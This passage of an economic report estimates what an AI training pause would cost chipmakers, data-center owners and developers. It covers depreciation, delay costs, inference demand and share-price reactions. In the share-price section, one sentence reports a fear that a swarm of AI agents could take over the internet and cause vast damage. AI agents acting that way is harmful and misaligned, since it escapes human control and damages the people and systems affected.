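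Depreciation also leaves out the return that investors require. If the site would have earned just enough to repay its cost with 6 percent interest, two idle years at the start would cost about $30 billion in present value instead of $25 billion. The difference is small enough that book value still gives a reasonable estimate of the loss.

Reuse has to be measured in money, not hours of use. If a research halt released large numbers of accelerators at once, their owners would have to cut prices to find new customers. A site that stayed fully busy at half the usual rental price would count as half reuse at best, since its electricity would cost the same as before. If a hardware halt stopped sales of new accelerators, the existing ones would become scarcer, and their owners might earn more than they had expected. The claims formula would deduct that extra profit as a gain.

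The company would lose much less on a half-finished site than on a finished one, because builders usually install the chips last. If it had completed the $35 billion of buildings but not yet bought any servers, a two-year wait would cost it about $4.3 billion in interest at 6 percent, plus upkeep of the empty site. This assumes that it could postpone the servers without a penalty. Advance notice would therefore help data-center owners as well as chipmakers, unless the owners used the time to rush in more equipment.

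Removing Amazon's non-cloud spending leaves roughly $650 billion of the four companies' 2026 capex. On that amount, the no-reuse rate gives a loss of about $164 billion over two years, and half reuse gives $82 billion. Both figures are far too high for a real pause because they assume the companies bought everything for training, whereas much of the equipment already serves customers.

### What a year's delay costs

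A pause would delay a data center that has not opened yet rather than strand its equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the financial effect of such delays to compare countries as locations for AI data centers and to argue that democracies should build them faster. Their model covers a new 100-megawatt site, measured by the power its computing equipment can draw. In the United States, opening such a site a year late reduces its value by $543 million, or a little over 5 percent of roughly $10 billion. That is more than the site would lose if electricity prices doubled for its whole life.

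The main assumptions are:

- The site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which initially rent for $10 an hour each. The price then falls as newer chips appear.
- Customers use the chips 70 percent of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years.
- The owner pays for the site out of its own cash and discounts future income at 6 percent a year after inflation.
- The site runs for 12 years, after which its remaining value is eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization.

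The authors say that the financial analysis is similar for a one-gigawatt site, since most costs rise in proportion to computing capacity. Multiplying by ten gives the following:

| Delay | Loss for 100 megawatts | Loss per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| 1 year | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.8 billion |

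Losses in the model do not rise evenly with the length of the delay. The model discounts cash year by year, so one extra month can move a chip purchase into the following year and lower the estimated loss. Losses generally rise by about $550 million for each additional year of delay, and a two-year delay would cost around $11 billion per gigawatt.

Nearly all of this is interest. Receiving $10 billion of value a year late, at a discount rate of 6 percent, costs

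$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) = $566 million

which is close to the model's own result. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to how profitable the site would have been. If it were worth $5 billion instead of $10 billion, the delay would cost about half as much. The authors acknowledge that their revenue estimates are much less certain than their cost estimates.

The model would greatly understate the loss for a site whose chips are already installed. A 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or up to $2.4 billion in a year. An owner that had to switch off a new site for a year could lose most of that, since the electricity saved would be worth comparatively little. The loss would be about four times the cost of opening a year late, because an owner who opens late also buys the chips later and still gets their full working life.

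The paper describes another cost of delay that the $543 million does not appear to include. An AI developer whose data center is late falls behind its rivals, which use their computing to build better models and win its customers. A global pause would hold back the rivals too, so companies could not reasonably claim for this loss. They could claim for it if some countries stayed outside the treaty and their developers kept training.

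Some data centers would have opened late even without a pause. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. A common question on Alphabet's November investor call was how it would deal with local moratoria on data centers, which had become an issue in the US elections (Alphabet, 2026). A claims body should compare the actual opening date with a realistic one, which may be later than the announced date.

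### If the boom would have ended anyway

These estimates all assume that companies would have kept investing and earning as planned. Governments paying the compensation could object that the AI boom might have collapsed even without a treaty. Investors would then have lost much of the money anyway, and the fund would be compensating them for their own bad decisions.

The companies' cash flow gives this objection some support. Their combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, fell to $62 billion over the last four quarters from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* (2026), and −$9.1 billion in the third, when its capex was 121 percent of the cash from its operations.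 Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by issuing debt and $12.4 billion by selling new shares.

Companies with less cash depend more on lenders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Oracle has paid for its data centers mainly with debt. They also cite a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers' own cash will cover only about half of the $2.9 trillion of data-center spending expected through 2029. Lenders and outside investors would have to supply the remaining $1.5 trillion or so. If lenders lost confidence, much of the construction would stop even without a treaty.

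Alphabet's position is less worrying than its cash flow suggests. Its third-quarter free cash flow was reduced by a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine and $3.2 billion spent on building up inventory, largely for sales of its own AI chips. Without those two items, it would have been about −$0.7 billion. Operating income rose by 30 percent. Alphabet could quickly have plenty of cash again if it slowed its investment, which Oracle might find harder.

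A claims body could allow for a bust by weighting the two possible futures:

claim = (1 − p) × loss if the boom had continued + p × loss if it had ended anyway

where p is the probability of a bust. Suppose a pause would cost a company $40 billion in a continuing boom but only $5 billion in a bust, when it would have had few customers to lose. A 20 percent chance of a bust reduces the claim to $33 billion, and a 40 percent chance reduces it to $26 billion.

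The effect is larger for a long pause because the risk accumulates. Suppose a company would lose $10 billion of profit in each of five years if the boom continued. If the boom has a 15 percent chance of ending each year, and the company's losses from the pause fall to zero once it ends, the chance that the boom is still going in the fifth year is 0.85⁵, or 44 percent. The expected loss over the five years is $31.5 billion instead of $50 billion.

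A tribunal that has already raised the discount rate to reflect the risk of a bust should not also apply this weighting, because that would count the same risk twice. The Carnegie model's 6 percent is a low rate that reflects how cheaply big technology companies can raise money, so a tribunal using it could still adjust separately for the risk of a bust.

The probability p can't be observed, and a pause would make it harder to estimate afterward. If AI investment collapsed six months into a pause, companies would blame the treaty, while governments would argue that the boom would have ended anyway. It would be safer to agree on a value for p before the pause starts, perhaps using bond and share prices from before the talks began.

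Debt also affects who can claim. Suppose the owner of the $100 billion site borrowed $60 billion to build it, and the site loses $25 billion of value. The loss falls first on the shareholders, who put in $40 billion, and the lenders can still recover their money because the site would sell for $75 billion. Compensating both the owner and the lenders would make the fund pay for the same loss twice. The owner might still run out of cash, because at 6 percent it would owe $3.6 billion of interest a year on a site that earned nothing. A government loan for the length of the pause could prevent a bankruptcy for much less than compensating the full $25 billion loss.

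### Evidence of unmet demand

The companies' best answer to the bust objection is that they still cannot meet demand. In July Alphabet's chief executive said the company was still "supply constrained" (Google, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Its models were processing about 22 billion tokens, or fragments of text, per minute for developers and business customers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent in the third quarter to $30.7 billion (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

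Suppliers describe the same shortage. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports that Intel said it could not ship enough to meet demand because it lacked packaging, memory and other components. Microsoft's lower guidance also resulted from late deliveries, not a lack of customers.

This evidence makes a bust in the next year less likely, so a claims body could reasonably assume a low probability of one when assessing a short pause. It is much weaker evidence about the fifth year, because customers can sign large contracts while investors are funding them and later fail to pay. Meta concedes that its Muse model is still very expensive to run and expects it to become profitable only after large gains in efficiency and more revenue.

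Unmet demand also weakens the companies' claims for stranded assets. If customers are waiting for computing, a hyperscaler could rent them the machines freed by a pause, and its loss would be close to the figure in the bottom row of the table for the $100 billion site. To claim a larger loss, a company would have to show that the waiting customers also wanted the machines for training, or that they would pay much less for other uses.

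## How much inference demand offsets the losses

At the end of 2025, about 19 percent of the world's AI computing went to work that a research halt would stop, and 2 to 4 percent to work that a run cap would stop. The owners of those chips would lose money only if they could not rent them out for something else. The obvious alternative is inference, which customers have wanted more of in 2026 than the industry could supply. Whether this shortage would continue during a pause depends mainly on whether people would keep finding new uses for existing models.

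### Who uses the world's AI computing

AI developers seldom disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the number from power capacity, cloud bills and chip purchases. It converts each kind of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its maximum 8-bit operations per second with an H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

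Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
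| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's statements about its data centers |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. They cover research, training and inference, on rented chips as well as owned ones.

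Epoch AI estimates each range by simulation. It gives every uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws from those ranges many times, and reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. For OpenAI, it starts from 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity and converts this into chips using the power that each generation of Nvidia chip needs. A separate check based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

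The estimates for Google and Meta are much weaker. Google owned about 5.0 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69 percent were running, and DeepMind may have used 46 percent of those. Epoch AI says the last figure involves a lot of guesswork and could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The two main pieces of evidence for Anthropic are inconsistent. According to OpenAI's memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing. This could be because Anthropic's capacity grew mostly toward the end of the year, or because it paid less for its chips.

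If the errors in the five estimates were unrelated, the total would probably lie between about 5.2 million and 7.5 million. Some of the errors are related, so the true range is somewhat wider.

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but customers had not yet installed all of them. The main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that 16 million were operating, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use. A two-quarter delay lowers the figure to 12 million. The five developers' 6.1 million is 38 percent of the higher figure and 51 percent of the lower one. But a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, and Epoch AI thinks the five probably used less than half of the total. The rest of the world's AI chips are used to recommend advertisements and social media posts, generate images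 and video, or run models from smaller developers.

### How developers divide their computing

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. It spent about $8 billion on research compute, enough for roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, research took about $5 billion of a reported $6.8 billion in compute spending, or nearly three quarters.

Other developers seem to spend a larger share on research. Epoch AI worked out from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. MiniMax and Z.ai, two small Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, spent 79 percent and 95 percent of their computing budgets on research. Both are too small to affect the world total, but they show that a developer with few customers has little inference work for its idle chips.

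The 2026 figures do not show how the split between research and inference has changed, because they combine the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November put Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic also reports computing as a single line in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts that line at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, when revenue was $33.2 billion.

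The research share can still be roughly bounded, because it depends on how much of its revenue Anthropic spent on serving customers:

| Serving cost as a share of revenue | Serving cost | Research share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $13.3 billion | 29 percent |
| 30 percent | $10.0 billion | 47 percent |
| 20 percent | $6.6 billion | 65 percent |

In 2025 Anthropic spent 60 percent of its revenue on serving its models. At that share, serving would have cost $19.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than the company's entire computing bill for the period, so the share must have fallen a good deal.

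Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. The $9.7 billion is more than the $8.9 billion that Sacra's figures leave for all of Anthropic's computing in those six months, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. If the $2.4 billion is right, research took 73 percent of the $8.9 billion. But serving would then have cost only 15 percent of revenue, a quarter of the 2025 rate, and the $2.4 billion may leave out the cost of serving free users. An even split between research and serving is still a reasonable assumption for the large developers, though Anthropic's research share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

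A cap on training runs would affect only a small part of research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, data generation and models that the companies never released. The paper priced each final run from the number of operations it needed, the speed chips achieve in practice and the rental price of a chip.

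The MiniMax figure is the least certain. It depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the figure falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending rather than computing operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Spending is the better measure for compensation, since a chip's owner earns the same rent whether the chip is busy or idle.

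### The exposed share

These estimates combine as follows:

exposed share = developers' share of world computing × research share × fraction of research stopped

A research halt stops all research, so its exposed share is 38 percent × 50 percent, or about 19 percent (3.1 million H100-equivalents). A run cap stops only the 10 to 23 percent of research compute that goes to final runs, so its exposed share is about 2 to 4 percent (0.3 to 0.7 million H100-equivalents).

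The calculation assumes that all five developers divide their computing as OpenAI did in 2025, although the figures for Anthropic already differ. Changing that assumption matters about as much as changing the estimate of how many chips were operating:

| Research share at the five developers | Research halt, 16 million operating | Research halt, 12 million operating | Run cap, 16 million operating |
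|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 15 percent | 20 percent | 1.5–3.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 19 percent | 26 percent | 2–4 percent |
| 70 percent | 27 percent | 36 percent | 3–6 percent |

The results in the middle column are probably too high because they use unchanged estimates for Google and Meta. But the calculation leaves out Chinese developers and any frontier research at Microsoft and Amazon.

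Under a run cap, the direct loss would be close to zero, because developers are short of computing for experiments and could use the freed chips for them immediately. A research halt would stop those experiments too, so its cost depends much more on inference demand for the chips.

### Why new orders could fall further

Chipmakers sell new chips, and the five developers' share of those is larger than their share of installed chips. Suppose the world has 100 chips at the start of a year and 300 at the end, matching the threefold growth Epoch AI estimates for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic start with about 18 chips and end with 73, a fourfold increase. The other three developers start with 20 and end with 60, a threefold increase. The five therefore take 95 of the 200 new chips, or 48 percent. If they use half for research, the exposed share is 24 percent of new purchases, compared with 19 percent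 of installed chips.

A research halt would also free 19 of the original 100 chips, and each one moved to inference could replace a new one. If demand for inference stayed on its earlier path, data-center owners would need 67 fewer new chips that year, a third of the year's purchases, because they would not need the 48 that research would have added and could reuse the 19 it had released. Reuse would therefore reduce data-center owners' losses partly at the expense of Nvidia and its suppliers. The drop in purchases would be somewhat smaller in later years, because there would be no more research chips to release.

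Developers may also be changing the share of their computing that goes to research. If a developer quadrupled its chips over a year while lowering the research share from 50 to 40 percent, research would take 37 percent of the new chips. A claims body would need each developer's purchasing plans from before the treaty talks, because last year's split could overstate or understate research's share of new chips.

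### How rental prices would respond

Owners of chips freed from training would have to cut prices to rent them out, and would also earn less on the chips that already served customers. The income they recovered would depend on the elasticity of demand, ε, as it does for memory makers.

Suppose owners rent out 100 units of computing at $1 each, and a research halt takes away the customers for 19 of them. To keep every chip busy, the remaining customers would have to use 100 units instead of 81, an increase of 23 percent. The price would have to fall to

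new price = $1 × (100 ÷ 81)^(−1/ε)

If demand is elastic, with ε equal to 2, the price falls to 90 cents and owners earn $90. They would have earned $81 by leaving the 19 units idle, so they recover $9 of the lost $19, or 47 percent.

If demand is inelastic (ε = 0.5), the price falls to 66 cents. Owners earn $66 and lose $34, which is $15 more than they would have lost by leaving the chips idle. As with memory prices, a treaty fund could reasonably refuse to cover the extra $15, because users would gain from the lower price.

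Long contracts would protect many owners of AI computing in the short run. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and developers rent much of it for years at a time. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. It owes much of the money no matter how little computing it uses. During a research halt, Anthropic would have to keep paying while it looked for other customers, so it would bear the first loss. The owners would lose money if Anthropic could not pay, or when it renewed its contracts.

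Nobody has measured ε for AI computing with the models held fixed. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that use was growing faster than costs were falling, so total spending kept rising. That would suggest elastic demand if nothing else had changed, but the models were also improving. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Some of the extra use was probably a response to lower prices, but Anthropic's accounts do not separate it from the use that better models attracted.

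### The shortage of computing in 2026

The elasticity matters less if demand for computing already exceeds supply at today's prices. Owners would lose nothing if the remaining users wanted 23 percent more computing at those prices than they can get now.

Rental prices suggest strong demand for the chips that a pause in training would free. The price of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, but prices per chip-hour rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its total, and told investors that it cost significantly more than computing under multi-year contracts. That extra cost was one of the two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

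One large deal suggests an even steeper rise. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, presumably Nvidia Blackwells, which is about $11.50 per chip-hour. Three-year contracts for Blackwell chips cost $3.30 to $3.96 per chip-hour in August 2025. The contract terms differ, so the comparison is rough, but a threefold difference is hard to explain without scarcity.

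Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the supply of tokens grows three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, demand would outgrow supply by another 23 percent in about ten weeks, enough to fill every chip that a research halt had freed. This is a rough estimate, and Epoch AI cautions that the two growth rates are difficult to compare directly. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

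Research causes part of the computing shortage. Epoch AI thinks the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason for this year's higher prices, and both companies use much of their computing for research. A research halt would therefore lower prices from today's level, before accounting for any change in inference demand.

### Why inference might not fill the gap

All this evidence comes from a period when developers released better models every few months. New models can do work that older ones failed at, so part of the growth in demand would probably stop when the releases stopped.

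Anthropic's third-quarter results give this argument some support. Its revenue grew by 47 percent, down from 144 percent the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were impressive. Sacra similarly reports that companies move work between the two developers as new releases change which model is best. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it would lose to rivals if this failed.

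However, customers who move to a better rival are still using AI. No rival could release a better model during a global pause, so this evidence reflects competition between developers more than total demand. Growth of 47 percent in a quarter is also rapid for a company whose newest products were unpopular.

The size of the offset depends heavily on how much of the growth in demand is due to new models. Tenfold growth is roughly 3.2 times 3.2. If new models account for one of those two factors, demand would grow 3.2-fold a year without them, about as fast as the supply of tokens. The shortage would stop getting worse, and inference could absorb the freed chips only to the extent that customers were already waiting. If demand only doubled each year while supply kept growing at its current rate, chip owners would soon have far more computing than they could rent at a good price. They would then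 cancel orders for new chips, and much of the loss would pass to Nvidia and its suppliers.

Demand could also fall quickly, because most of Anthropic's customers can cut their use with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Some customers might postpone projects until the pause ended. For example, a bank that expected much better models in two years could delay rebuilding its software around the current ones.

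Competition would probably reduce prices too. If developers could not offer better models, they would have to compete on price and on the products around the models. Companies can already run open-weight models, which anyone can download, through independent providers. Customers might use far more AI while developers earned less from it, and developers who earned less would spend less on computing.

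Filling the chips would take a very large amount of work. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, where an agent is a frontier model carrying out a long task on its own. Nineteen percent of that capacity would run 6 million to 32 million agents, all of which would need paying customers around the clock.

Some research clusters may also be poorly suited to inference. Their builders may have chosen remote sites with cheap electricity and paid for expensive connections between chips. Distance from users would matter for a spoken conversation, but hardly at all for an agent that spends an hour writing software. Most inference does not need the expensive connections, so the money spent on them would be wasted, although the chips would still work.

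SpaceX has shown that a cluster can switch users quickly. Its AI developer, then called xAI, had used the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic may use some of these chips for research, so the deal is weaker evidence that a cluster can be switched to inference than that it can be switched to a new user.

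### Where research and inference overlap

Research and inference are less distinct than the exposed share implies. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and takes a large part of the computing. Developers also use existing models to generate training data, test new models and write research code. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

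Chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning already run inference, the same kind of work that customers pay for. This should make them easier to reuse, since a developer could switch them to serving users without rebuilding the site.

The exposed share also depends on whether the treaty lets developers use existing models to generate training data. If this takes up a third of research compute and the treaty allows it because it does not itself change any model, the exposed share under a research halt would fall from 19 percent to about 13 percent. Compensation would be lower, but the pause would be weaker because developers could stockpile data to use when it ended. If the treaty banned the practice, inspectors would have to tell whether a model was answering a customer or producing data for its developer, and the computation for both can look much the same.

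### Growth that does not need new models

Companies have adopted AI much more slowly than developers have improved it, so use of existing models would have room to grow during a pause. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

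Better models explain some of that increase, and nobody can separate their effect from the rest. But large organizations take time to change how they work, even when a model is already good enough. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, many of whom have presumably not yet found much use for it. PwC reportedly cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Other insurers could do the same during a pause with the models they have now.

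A pause might encourage some of these projects. At present, a company that builds its software around one model may have to rebuild it when a better one appears a few months later. If a pause kept the model current for two years, the company would have longer to recover the cost. This would offset some of the demand lost from customers who preferred to wait, though it is hard to say how much.

Developers can also make existing models more useful without a new training run, by giving them tools, better instructions or several attempts at a problem. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and found that most improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some of the techniques involve a little further training, which a research halt might forbid, and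 the models of 2023 may have had more room for improvement. But several work by using more inference. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 agents running on an existing Claude model had helped to identify a new enzyme system by searching biological data, processing 210 million tokens in 21 hours.

Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Such gains in efficiency raise total spending on computing if demand is elastic, because cheaper agents bring in enough new work, but leave more chips without customers if demand is inelastic.

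If a one-year research halt began in today's market, it seems reasonable to assume that inference would recover between half and nearly all of the rental income from the freed chips. The remaining loss would then equal the rent on at most 10 percent of the world's AI computing. Recovery would be close to half if demand were elastic and no customers were waiting, and it would be nearly complete only if the current shortage lasted.

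The offset is much harder to estimate for a five-year halt. There has not yet been a year without new AI models, so inference demand could offset all of the losses or almost none. A treaty fund could avoid guessing by paying in arrears. Each quarter, a claims body could observe rental prices and the number of idle chips, but not the sales a chipmaker would have made. It would still have to decide how much of any fall in prices the pause had caused, but it would not pay for chips that were expected to sit idle and were rented instead.

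## What share prices and a market model imply

Share prices can be used to estimate the cost of a pause without relying on a claimant's own forecast. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, chip shares fell by almost 6 percent, while shares in the hyperscalers Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Four months earlier, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, had published a model in which a two-year pause costs chipmakers more than half of their market value and hyperscalers a third. The share movements and the model both point to heavy losses for chipmakers, but only the model shows losses for hyperscalers, and neither gives a figure that a company could claim.

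### How an event study works

An event study estimates the cost of an event from the change in share prices when news of it arrives. Economists first subtract the move that a share would probably have made anyway, given what the whole market did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − beta × market's return

Beta measures how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. News seldom makes an event certain, so the abnormal return reflects only part of the event's cost. Dividing by the change in probability gives the rest:

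full cost to shareholders = abnormal return × market value ÷ change in probability

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a beta of 1.5, and its shares fall 5 percent on a day when the market falls 2 percent. The market accounts for 3 points of the fall, so the abnormal return is −2 percent, or −$2 billion. If the news raised the probability of a pause by 20 percentage points, the pause itself would cost shareholders $10 billion. If it raised the probability by only 5 points, the cost would be $40 billion.

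The method works best when the news is a surprise, nothing else important happens that day, and there is some way to measure the change in probability. The September 2026 news was a surprise, but it did not meet the other two conditions.

### Chip shares on 14 September

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. According to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for a slowdown, and Elon Musk signaled support.

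On Monday morning in New York, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a common measure of chip shares, fell almost 6 percent and Nvidia more than 3 percent. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Alphabet rose almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, while Amazon fell about 1.6 percent. The chip losses lasted until the close:

| Share or index | Main business | Change at the close |
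|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chip companies | −5.86 percent |
| Nvidia | AI accelerators | −3.36 percent |
| AMD | Processors and accelerators | −4.40 percent |
| Broadcom | Custom accelerators | −4.77 percent |
| Marvell | Custom and networking chips | −7.32 percent |
| SK hynix | Memory | −6.35 percent |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory and electronics | −4.05 percent |
| S&P 500 communication services | Includes Alphabet and Meta | +2.79 percent |
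| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −0.48 percent |

The American chip figures come from *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026), the Korean ones from *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (Lee, 2026), and the sector figure from *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026). Alphabet and Meta make up much of the communication services sector, so their morning gains probably held.

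Toolmakers' shares fell further than Nvidia's. Voss (2026), in *Nvidia, Micron und ASML stürzen ab*, reports that Applied Materials lost at least 7.1 percent and that ASML fell markedly in European trading. This fits the tendency of tool orders to fall further than chip sales when growth slows. Moadel (2026), in *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff*, reports that memory shares also fell before the New York market opened, with Micron down 6 percent and a fund of memory shares down 7 percent, compared with 2 percent for a fund tracking the largest Nasdaq companies.

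Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose 12 to 14 percent. Investors were evidently reacting to the warning about hacking as well as to the prospect of slower AI development, so the day's price moves are harder to interpret as their judgment of a pause.

### Two explanations for the hyperscalers' gains

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the companies selling AI infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers buying it. If AI improved more slowly, hyperscalers could stop adding data centers and earn money from those they already had. Their revenue could keep rising while their capex fell. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply increased its cash flow.

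Canceling an investment makes a company more valuable only if investors expect the investment to earn less than it costs. Suppose a hyperscaler plans to buy $100 billion of servers. If investors think the income from them is worth $90 billion, canceling the purchase adds $10 billion to the company's value. If Luria's explanation is right, investors doubted that the next round of spending would pay for itself, and hyperscalers would have little basis for claiming lost profit on data centers they had not yet built.

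A hyperscaler might still make such an investment for fear of losing customers to rivals that keep building. No hyperscaler would want to stop alone, but each could gain if all stopped together. A global pause could produce that gain, but a slowdown by one or two developers would not.

Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up. He also pointed out that China was not slowing, and one of its leading developers, Z.ai, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

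If Ives is right, Meta's shares rose because its rivals might slow down while it carried on. A global pause would bind Meta too, so it would not get this advantage. The fall in chip shares fits Luria's explanation better, since chipmakers would have lost little if spending was safe. But other news that day could have caused much of the fall.

### Other news and ordinary volatility

No one had announced a moratorium on training. Luria said that until the developers announced one, "they're not actually slowing down." Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic signaled any change to its training budget. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, said nobody was calling for lower capex or an end to training, though many investors had started asking what would happen if training slowed.

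Several other developments could have lowered share prices on the same day:

- Saudi Arabia had shut a major oil pipeline. The price of Brent crude passed $108 a barrel in the morning and closed at $105.68, up 1 percent.
- The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent. Higher yields reduce the present value of distant profits, which matters most for fast-growing companies.
- Traders put the probability of an interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve that week at about 90 percent.
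- Altman confirmed that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing to 2027. This may explain much of the 10 percent fall in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors.

SK hynix's fall is weaker evidence about a pause because the timing of interest rate news makes Korean share prices especially hard to interpret. According to *코스피 '6700선' 붕괴⋯AI 속도조절론·美 금리 '겹악재'* (성, 2026), the expected probability of a September rate rise rose from about 60 to 87 percent after new US inflation data. The data came out on Friday 11 September, after Seoul had closed but shortly before New York opened. American investors could therefore react to it on Friday, while Korean investors had to react to both the data and Amodei's essay on Monday.

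Chip shares have also fallen about as far on days without any news of a slowdown. If they usually move twice as far as the S&P 500, which is a plausible beta, the abnormal return on 14 September was −5.86 + 2 × 0.48 = −4.9 percent. The same calculation gives similar results for two days last summer:

| Date in 2026 | Chip index | S&P 500 | Abnormal return | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | −7.9 percent | −1.44 percent | −5.0 percent | Debt-funded AI spending, interest rates |
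| 7 July | −4.65 percent | −0.45 percent | −3.8 percent | Disappointment with Samsung's results |
| 14 September | −5.86 percent | −0.48 percent | −4.9 percent | Calls for slower AI development |

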